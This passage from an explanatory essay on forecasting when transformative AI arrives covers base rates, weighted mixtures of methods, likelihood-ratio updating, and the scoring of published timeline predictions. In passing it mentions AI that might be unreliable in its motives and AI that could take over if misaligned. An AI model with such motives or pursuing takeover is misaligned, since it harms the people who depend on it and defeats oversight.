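| 1 in 300 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 4.1% | 12.3% |

These low figures come almost entirely from the first guess of a 0.33% chance per year, which 70 years of failure reduced only to 0.27%. With that guess, someone in 1956 would have expected to wait 299 years for an even chance of success. Davidson based the guess on comparisons such as a list of 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals, which took a median of 75 years to reach. He calls these arguments fairly weak and accepts that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

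A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. That is a fair objection to the exact number, but the method doesn't require identifying the first trial. A forecaster can choose *N* by asking how likely success seemed over the first 50 or 100 years. The method's assumption that every year has the same underlying chance of success also matters less than it seems to. Davidson tried versions in which AGI takes several steps in sequence, and after a few decades they agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two.

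The method's serious weakness is that it gives a year in the 1960s, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2026, and takes no account of how close AI has come to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. AI now writes much of the code at the companies developing it, so leaving out that evidence is more likely to make the estimates too low.

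### Counting growth in computing power

Davidson's framework also works with other kinds of trial. One version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far as one trial, so a tenfold increase is worth 231 trials. This version fits the view that computing power drives progress and that nobody knows even roughly how many more tenfold increases AGI will need.

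The forecaster then has to convert the first-year chance into a chance per trial. Davidson assumes in his central case that total research effort in a typical field grows 4.3% a year, and that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research effort. On those assumptions, about 21 of the new trials equal one ordinary year.

Applying this to 2026 takes two steps. From the first dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, computing power grew by about 21 factors of ten, which is equivalent to 228 ordinary years of failure. But at the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, each new year is worth 7.6 ordinary ones, so the next three are worth 23. The chance of AGI within three years is then

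$$\frac{23}{300 + 228 + 23 - 1} \approx 4\%$$

This is five times the calendar-year figure. Over ten years the chance is about 13% if the growth in computing power continues, or 9% if it slows to doubling each year after 2030. Counting this way makes past failures lower the estimate more, but the expected growth raises it by a larger amount.

The year the count starts also matters. Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000, and someone who thinks AGI was out of reach before then should ignore the earlier failures. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, starting in 2000 raises Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 from 22% to 28%.

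Davidson made three versions of his forecast. Their central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting computing power. He initially gave each version a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced each version's weight according to how strongly it had predicted AGI by 2020. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

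A base rate also shows how much a forecaster is relying on more specific evidence. Someone who starts at 0.8% and ends at 34% for the next three years has multiplied the odds by about 60. Someone who starts at 4% needs to multiply them by only 12 to reach the same forecast. Both are strong claims about the evidence, but neither is absurd. Four independent test results would multiply the odds by 16 if each were twice as likely with AGI close as with AGI far off.

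### A worked mixture

To mix methods, a forecaster multiplies each method's cumulative probability by its weight and adds the results:

$$F(t) = \sum_i w_i F_i(t)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 100%. Each is roughly the probability that its method gives the best forecast. Each weight must stay the same for every date, or the cumulative probability could fall over time. All the forecasts must also be for the same event and use the same assumption about slowdowns.

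All the numbers in the following example are illustrative:

| Method | Weight | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of AI speeding up AI research | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Trend in capabilities | 30% | 35% | 80% |
| Survey | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Base rate, counting calendar years | 15% | 1% | 3% |
| **Mixture** | 100% | 34% | 63% |

For three years, the sum is 0.35 × 60 + 0.30 × 35 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.15 × 1, or just under 34%. The feedback model contributes 21 of those 34 points, so the three-year forecast depends mostly on how far we trust that model. The feedback model contributes only half of the ten-year figure, because the trend line also makes arrival within ten years likely.

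The mixture implies a hazard of about 13% a year for the first three years and 8% a year for the next seven. Its median is between six and seven years away, although none of the four methods has a median in that range. The feedback model reaches 50% in under three years and the trend model in about five, while the other two take much longer than ten years.

Changing the weights shows how much depends on them:

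| Weights (feedback, trend, survey, base rate) | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 10, 5 | 46% | 78% |
| 35, 30, 20, 15 | 34% | 63% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 27% | 52% |
| 10, 25, 35, 30 | 19% | 42% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the base rate to the feedback model raises the probability of arrival within three years by about six points. Even the most sceptical weights give nearly a one-in-five chance of arrival within three years, and even the most aggressive give more than a one-in-five chance of a wait longer than ten. So a forecaster who is very unsure of the weights can still conclude that neither outcome should be ruled out.

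No formula gives the right weights, but the methods' weaknesses can help in choosing them. The feedback model depends on guessed parameters, the trend model depends on a guessed threshold for transformative AI, and survey respondents have repeatedly predicted AI advances later than they happened. Only someone who distrusts all the specific evidence should give the base rate a large weight.

### Methods that share evidence

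In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a mixture of this kind in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each forecaster weighted three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. Another extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a guess at what the company would earn when it reaches the milestone. That revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

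The third method, which they trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. He also estimated that the gain above normal speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. At that rate, rising from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. This method also depends on a guess about the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder, but doubling that guess from 20 to 40 adds only about five months.

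The three methods gave very similar dates, but they are less independent than Kokotajlo implied. He was struck that they had agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. Each method is used only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same model then turns that amount into a date, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and software progress, so if those are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same people also chose all the finish lines. They concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his inputs for the full one.

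The four methods in the illustrative mixture overlap as well. The feedback and trend models may both start from METR's measurements, and many people who answer surveys have seen METR's graph. If forecasters gave every published model an equal weight, somebody could shift the result by publishing another model. With four equally weighted methods, the three-year figure is 27%. Adding a second feedback model much like the first would raise it to 33%, even though there would be no new evidence about AI. It is better to weight each family of methods and then divide that weight among the models in the family.

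An assumption that several models share needs its own probability. Suppose the 60% and 35% in the example both assume that success on benchmarks carries over to real work, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance that it doesn't. If the three-year figures would then be 10% for the feedback model and 5% for the trend model, their averages drop to 45% and 26%, and the mixture drops from 34% to 26%. These two models hold almost two thirds of the total weight and share the same error, so the mixture protects against it much less than one might expect from its four rows. The calculations below assume that the forecaster has already made such corrections, so they start from 34%.

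### Allowing for every method to be wrong

The date could also depend on something that no method considers. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One of his worries was that AI might be skilled enough to replace programmers but too unreliable in its judgement or motives for a company to depend on it.

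His adjustment is equivalent to assuming a 20% chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a probability of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Writing it this way requires the forecaster to state the probabilities that apply if the model is wrong. Those probabilities shouldn't be zero, because an unforeseen breakthrough could bring the date forward just as an unforeseen obstacle could delay it. Scott Alexander makes a similar allowance for late dates in his list of AI opinions for Astral Codex Ten. Part of the 25% he gives to dates after 2045 is for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

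In the illustrative mixture, suppose there is a 20% chance that all four methods are misleading, and that arrival would then have a 5% chance within three years and 20% within ten. The overall probability of arrival within three years falls from 34% to 28%, and within ten years from 63% to 54%. The base rate already accounts for some of this doubt, since it doesn't rely on any theory of AI. Someone who adds a separate allowance for the doubt should probably give the base rate less weight to avoid counting it twice.

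### Adding a deliberate slowdown

The figures so far assume no deliberate slowdown. Most proposed slowdowns would only delay transformative AI, so multiplying the figures by the chance of no slowdown would wrongly treat every slowdown as a permanent ban. For example, Thomas Larsen told Axios that the plan he published with Kokotajlo and four others in July 2026 would spread the final stage of development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

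Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays arrival by five years. The delay would push any arrival expected in the next three years past the three-year horizon, so the probability of arrival within three years falls by a fifth, from 28% to 22%. Only arrivals expected in years six to ten would move past the ten-year horizon. These account for about 18% of the total probability, so the probability of arrival within ten years falls by a fifth of that, or less than 4 points.

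| Stage of the calculation | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of four methods | 34% | 63% |
| With a 20% chance that all four mislead | 28% | 54% |
| With a 20% chance of a five-year slowdown | 22% | 51% |
| With a 20% chance of a permanent ban instead | 22% | 44% |

If a slowdown lasts more than three years, its exact length makes no difference to the three-year forecast but matters a good deal to the ten-year one. Survey answers may already allow for regulation or war, so a forecaster should raise the survey probabilities a little before combining them with models that assume no slowdown.

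### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

The final distribution in the example is wide, with about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and almost an even chance that it takes more than ten. Toby Ord, in *Broad timelines* (2026), argues that everyone's forecast should look roughly like this. He thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake, because the evidence can't settle it and people have to plan without an answer.

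Ord's main argument against a narrow forecast is that well-informed people who have studied the subject for years give very different dates. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although among equals that should happen about half the time. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable choice. As a rough illustration, assuming a constant hazard for each forecast and weighting the three equally gives a median of just under 12 years from 2023, with an 80% interval from a little over one year to more than 70.

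Ord also points out that even forecasters known for early dates have broad distributions. When he wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. His distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later ones. Ord thinks summarising this as "4 years" would mislead almost everyone, because most people would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

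Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Readers objected that these are different events and could happen years apart. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Broad timelines*, Ord agreed but said he wants to know the deadline for solving the alignment problem, which no precise definition captures. The answer to a question about AI doing 99% of remote jobs, for instance, might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people. Ord's loose definition is reasonable for planning, but it makes his forecast hard to combine with others, because some of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about what would count.

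The best reply to Ord is that recent evidence is strong enough to justify a narrower and earlier forecast. Disagreement should widen a forecast only if the people who disagree know the same things and are equally good at judging them. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that experts had no consensus, but that most seemed not to have thought much about the question. Since then METR has found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and panels of experts and superforecasters have kept underestimating AI. Someone who has followed this evidence has grounds to give less weight to people who haven't.

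Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how, in 2026, AI success on very large programming tasks with checkable results helped raise one estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The top comment on Ord's essay gave similar odds, perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter said that deferring to other experts would not shift these dates much, because it would add probability to very early dates as well as late ones.

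This reply is a stronger objection to Ord's median than to his call for a broad distribution. If the commenter's hazard stayed at about 15% a year, its level for years three to five, the 80% interval would run from about one year to fifteen. That is much narrower than Ord's, but still too wide to plan around a single date. The new evidence is also more about AI research than about the transformation of the world that Ord is forecasting. It is a good reason to expect the automation of AI research earlier, but much weaker evidence about how long the transformation would take to follow. A narrow forecast would need good measurements of quantities that are still guesses, such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress.

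### Forecasts available in December 2026

The table lists recent published forecasts, roughly from early to late:

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Assumes no slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Not stated |
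| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Yes |
| Kwa, METR, February 2026 | AI able to do over 99% of AI research tasks | Median 2032 | Yes |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, mid-2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Not stated |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Not stated |
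| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI on sale that beats most professionals at non-physical work | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 80% by 2099 | Not stated |

Much of the spread comes from forecasting different events, since the first four rows are for the automation of AI research and the others are for something broader. But Alexander and the expert panel both forecast AI that can do most professional work, and he gives 50% by 2034 while the panel's figures imply 20% by 2039. The panel's definition is stricter, though probably not by enough to explain that gap. Of the forecasts with a known month, only the first is more recent than METR's report on Anthropic, so some of the other forecasters may now expect earlier dates.

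## Updating a forecast and checking its record

How far a new finding, such as METR's report on Anthropic, should move a forecast depends on how likely that finding was in each possible future. The forecaster estimates the chance of seeing it if arrival is less than three years away, then the chance of seeing it if arrival is later. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds:

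$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{arrival within 3 years})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{later arrival})}$$

A forecaster who starts with a probability of 34%, as in the mixture of four methods, has odds of 34 to 66, or 0.52. Evidence that is three times as likely if arrival is near as if it is not raises the odds to 1.55, a probability of 61%.

### What makes evidence strong

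An impressive result can be weak evidence that transformative AI is near if the result was likely either way. Suppose a new model writes an entire web browser, and the forecaster would have given this a 90% chance if arrival is near and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the forecaster's probability that arrival is near rises only from 34% to 37%.

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect an Automated Coder by 2029. Their expectation must count slightly in favour of one arriving by then, because if nobody at the companies expected that, we would have good reason to doubt it.

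Evidence is weaker when the measurement behind it is unreliable. Suppose that a report of faster progress would appear in 60% of the futures where arrival is near and 20% of the others if its method is sound, but in 40% of both if the method is unsound. A 30% chance that the method is unsound lowers the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 2, and the updated forecast from 61% to 52%. Outsiders face this problem with METR's report, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

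Strong evidence about one milestone can also be almost worthless for another. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because AI companies may struggle to collect data in other fields. METR's findings were about as likely whether or not these people are right, so the findings give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

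Suppose the report raises someone's probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%, and they think Top-Expert-Dominating AI would then have a 30% chance of following before the year ends. Their probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 rises from 6% to only 18%. Lifland and colleagues give it 35% to 65%. Even someone certain of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would need to give the next step a 50% chance of following that year to reach 50%, and METR didn't measure anything that bears on that chance.

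### Indicators that separate a short horizon from a long one

In early 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman looked for observations that would be much more likely under one AGI timeline than another. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he described the slowest and fastest plausible paths to AGI and listed where they would diverge. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

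In the slow scenario, reasoning models help only with neatly packaged problems with clear answers. Agents get distracted, fall for scams and lose track of their plans, and the breakthroughs needed to fix this come only every few years. By 2035, AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. In the fast scenario, companies generate the training data they need, AI runs huge numbers of experiments, and computing power increasingly replaces human talent. Even in this scenario, Newman struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

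He expected that, on the fast path, many of his indicators would show major progress in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. The evidence so far is mixed:

| Indicator of the fast scenario | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | METR thinks Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Reasoning methods also work on tasks without clear answers | Models still do worse at work that needs judgement than at coding |
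| People use agents for longer real tasks | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March |
| Agents spread widely | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Companies are spending almost $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres |

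These indicators differ in strength. Spending could keep growing for years in the slow scenario if investors were wrong, so its growth has a modest likelihood ratio. Newman called the speed-up of AI research the most important indicator, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. In his slow scenario, AI already makes researchers' own work twice as fast, so a survey reporting a twofold gain in productivity would be little evidence for the fast scenario, while a doubling in the pace of progress would be much stronger evidence.

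Progress on tasks without clear answers would probably be the most informative next development, because it bears on the step that Tadepalli thinks METR's report leaves open. Newman also wanted to see at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI keep learning on the job. This is the easiest indicator for forecasters to interpret to suit their views, because each decides what counts as a breakthrough.

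### How three forecasters changed their minds

When Jurkovic published his planning guide in December 2024, his median forecast for AGI was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because AI had fallen a little short of his predictions for 2025. On 17 November he moved it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's report. His expected wait went from three years to almost four, then to 13 months.

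The AI Futures Project has changed direction too. In May 2025, weeks after publishing AI 2027, Lifland lengthened his forecast somewhat in response to feedback, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The new model of December 2025 moved the dates later again, and the two updates that followed moved them earlier:

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
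|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Better modelling of how AI helps AI research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and more impressive coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue |

The December dates come from the April update's comparison and are slightly earlier than those published at the time. In April, after switching to METR's new set of tasks and adding newly tested models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

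The August medians do not show how much more confident Kokotajlo is than Lifland. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's 80% interval as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland also made the larger revision later. Zvi records that after METR's report, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

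Lifland and colleagues calculate from that report that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They updated by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which applies the likelihood-ratio rule to every simulation at once. The remaining histories gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because most of the histories they had first kept were accelerating even faster.

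When a model gave an observation only a 4% chance, the forecaster also has to ask whether the model was wrong. If it was, the few simulations that match the observation may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This offers some reassurance, but most of those methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so any error in the data would affect them too. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold, which would justify a much smaller revision to the forecast.

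Cotra's forecast failed sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

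In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra says she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because it was so noisy. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that their time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

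It isn't clear that Cotra's second guess was better. Her January forecast was probably too low, but the second may have been too high. METR's older tasks cannot measure horizons that long, but Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, which is within Cotra's January range. METR's 131-day doubling time also takes a five-hour horizon to about 40 hours over the 13 months from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026.

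Cotra barely changed her forecast for the full automation of AI research. In January she had given it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 came out she thought 10% was about right again. Coding is only part of AI research, so a surprise about coding should change this forecast less than it changes a forecast about coding.

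Some revisions come from rethinking, without new evidence. A forecaster commenting on the April update first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again and found them close to Lifland's. He admitted in the AI Futures Project thread that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A change of a few months in a published median therefore does not mean much.

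### Scoring the dated predictions

Jurkovic's guide included a story of how AGI could arrive in three years, with events that readers can now check:

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI can competently do most two-hour software tasks in real work | End of 2025 | Too early. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks |
| Agents competently do coding tasks that take several days | End of 2026 | Right for tasks that are easy to check, doubtful for ordinary work |
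| AI company staff are thoroughly alarmed | End of 2026 | Largely right. More than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare for a slowdown |
| The US government takes near-total control of the AI companies | Late 2026 | Wrong so far |
| AGI | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

He was much better at predicting technology and its effect on insiders than at predicting government action. According to Mother Jones, outside auditors still get into AI companies only when company policy allows it, which is far short of nationalisation. Jurkovic had warned that even correct benchmark predictions would be only weak evidence for a three-year timeline, because benchmarks correspond loosely to real-world effects.

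AI 2027 contains many more measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantity's actual change with its predicted change. In February they found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. The August figure left out some of the oldest predictions, so the rise is not entirely due to faster progress.

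The pace gives a simple way to update the scenario's dates. If AI 2027 placed a milestone 20 months after its publication in April 2025, it would take 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. Those intervals end in mid-2027 and early 2028, the two dates that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* derives for the Automated Coder.

The results behind the 65% average were uneven. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the prediction. Revenue was at 80%, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since passed the scenario's figure. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the research speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027. So large a change in nine months probably reflects poor measurement as well as real acceleration.

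The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate, but China has not merged its AI projects as forecast for mid-2026. The forecasters also think OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached the security level described in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect the survey they chose was a poor measure of this.

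Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast and had to choose which metrics to count and how to weight them. Averaging over individual predictions, for example, gives a pace of 75% in February instead of 65%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that the mid-2025 predictions were about one month late by the end of that September. Taking six months to make five months of predicted progress is a pace of 83%, but these were the easiest predictions to verify. Naam is more critical because he compares the scenario with real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that it greatly overestimates the tasks AI can handle there.

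Kokotajlo also published an earlier year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said in 2025 that a reader who didn't notice the publication date could take the scenario for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years. One such success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the years ahead, because a steady trend is easier to predict than the moment when AI takes over its own development.

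Most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd's own March 2025 projections for the end of 2026 have already proved too low.

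Redwood Research has acknowledged a similar mistake. It had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimates that it is about 20 times as long. Admitting a specific error is more useful than giving a revised date, because other forecasters can check their own reasoning for the same error.

### Is AGI always a few years away?

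Sceptics often complain that the predicted date keeps getting later. In 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term and never had been. He argued that the US had built its national policy and was rebuilding its economy around a fantasy.

A receding date does not have to be a mistake. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* a year and the milestone has not arrived by year *t*, the chance of waiting at least *m* more years is

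$$\frac{(1-h)^{t+m}}{(1-h)^{t}} = (1-h)^{m}$$

With a constant hazard of 21% a year, the median remaining wait is three years, regardless of how long the forecaster has already waited. At the end of 2026, the median forecast is therefore 2029. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast moves to 2030, even though the forecaster's assumptions haven't changed.

A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should move the forecast date back even faster. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to a forecast with a median of 3 years and one with a median of 30. The combined median is just under 8 years. If three years pass without arrival or any other news, the weight on the early forecast falls to 35%, and the median time remaining rises to about 13 years.

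But the excuse wears out, because each uneventful year is evidence against a high hazard:

| Years without arrival | Chance of this if the median was 3 years | Chance of this if the median was 30 years | Likelihood ratio in favour of the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 93% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 25% | 87% | 3.5 |
| 9 | 13% | 81% | 6.5 |
| 15 | 3% | 71% | 23 |

Someone who has said "three years" for 15 years has therefore been either very unlucky or wrong, but saying it for only three years is little evidence of error. The complaint fits Moravec, whose predicted date for AGI moved from 2010 to 2040, much better than it fits the forecasters discussed here. Jurkovic and Kokotajlo first published their AGI dates of around 2027 in the past few years, and both have since moved them later and then most of the way back.

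Critics can judge a forecaster before AGI arrives. If someone's 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time, or events they call 90% likely happen only 60% of the time, that counts against them. Confident predictions with a date, such as Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, are the quickest to test. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making that prediction but regrets that the company named no intermediate milestones, which people would have needed to tell along the way whether it was on track.

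Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, which range from a 35% to a 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, will also be a useful test. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster who gave it a 65% chance will have given that outcome 35%, while a sceptic who gave it a 10% chance will have given that outcome 90%. The likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would be a good reason to trust the sceptic more, but not to ignore the other forecaster. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down in 2027, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly, because they assume no such slowdown.

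Other warnings are too vague to score. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He didn't give a number, so if no such disaster happens by May 2027, that will be little evidence about his judgement. Bets could supply numbers, but people who expect superintelligence often have reasons to refuse them. When a commenter offered Jurkovic a bet on superintelligence by the middle of 2029, he declined for the time being because he was unsure that anyone would be alive to collect, or that money would still have value.

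### Why revisions should be hard to predict

A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. Suppose the evidence from the first example has a 60% chance of appearing if arrival is near and 20% if it isn't. Starting from 34%, the forecaster should expect the following:

| What happens | Chance | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence appears | 34% | 61% |
| The evidence does not appear | 66% | 20% |

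The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original 34%. Before any piece of evidence arrives, the expected change in the forecast is zero, even if the forecaster knows that the number will move and that a fall is more likely than a rise.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2029, not to the median date. On the constant-hazard curve with a three-year median, the first year has a 79% chance of passing without arrival. If it does, the probability of arrival by the original three-year deadline falls from 50% to 37%, and the median moves a year later. In the other 21% of cases, the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The average across both cases is still 50%, but most forecasters who follow this curve will move their median later in a series of small steps before the milestone arrives.

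Uncertainty can also grow as evidence comes in. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that the forecast might widen if automated coding began to look likely to arrive later, when computing power and staff will be growing more slowly.

Zvi uses much the same rule to criticise the revisions of November 2026. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. If the findings were predictable, forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier. Tadepalli, by contrast, thinks people are now updating too quickly. Both could be right, because a forecaster can be slow to accept that AI is speeding up research and then conclude too much from that about superintelligence.

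A long run of revisions in one direction is a sign of bias. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast earlier three times in a row since December 2025. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. Cotra's record is more suggestive. She moved her median for transformative AI about 12 years earlier between 2020 and 2022, and in 2026 she again found that she had underestimated progress in software. Forecasters who see that pattern in their own record should move their current dates earlier without waiting for another surprise. They should move them by less than the full size of their past errors, because several of those errors may come from underestimating the same few years of language-model progress.

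## Dividing effort between short and long horizons

The illustrative mixture of four methods gives a 34% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, a 29% chance that it arrives between three and ten years from now, and a 37% chance that it arrives later. The median is between six and seven years away, so the simplest plan, preparing for arrival at the median date, would target the least likely of the three periods. Planning only for the most likely period, after ten years, would be little better, because there is a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives sooner.

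### Expected value across horizons

A better method is to estimate what each action would achieve under each horizon and weight the results by probability:

$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \, v_i(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within horizon *i*, and $v_i(a)$ is what action *a* achieves if it does. Suppose a researcher can either start a project that pays off now or spend five years in training. The values in this example are illustrative:

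| Horizon | Probability | Project that pays off now | Five years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 34% | 10 | 0 |
| 3 to 10 years | 29% | 4 | 8 |
| Over 10 years | 37% | 1 | 10 |
| **Expected value** | | 4.9 | 6.0 |

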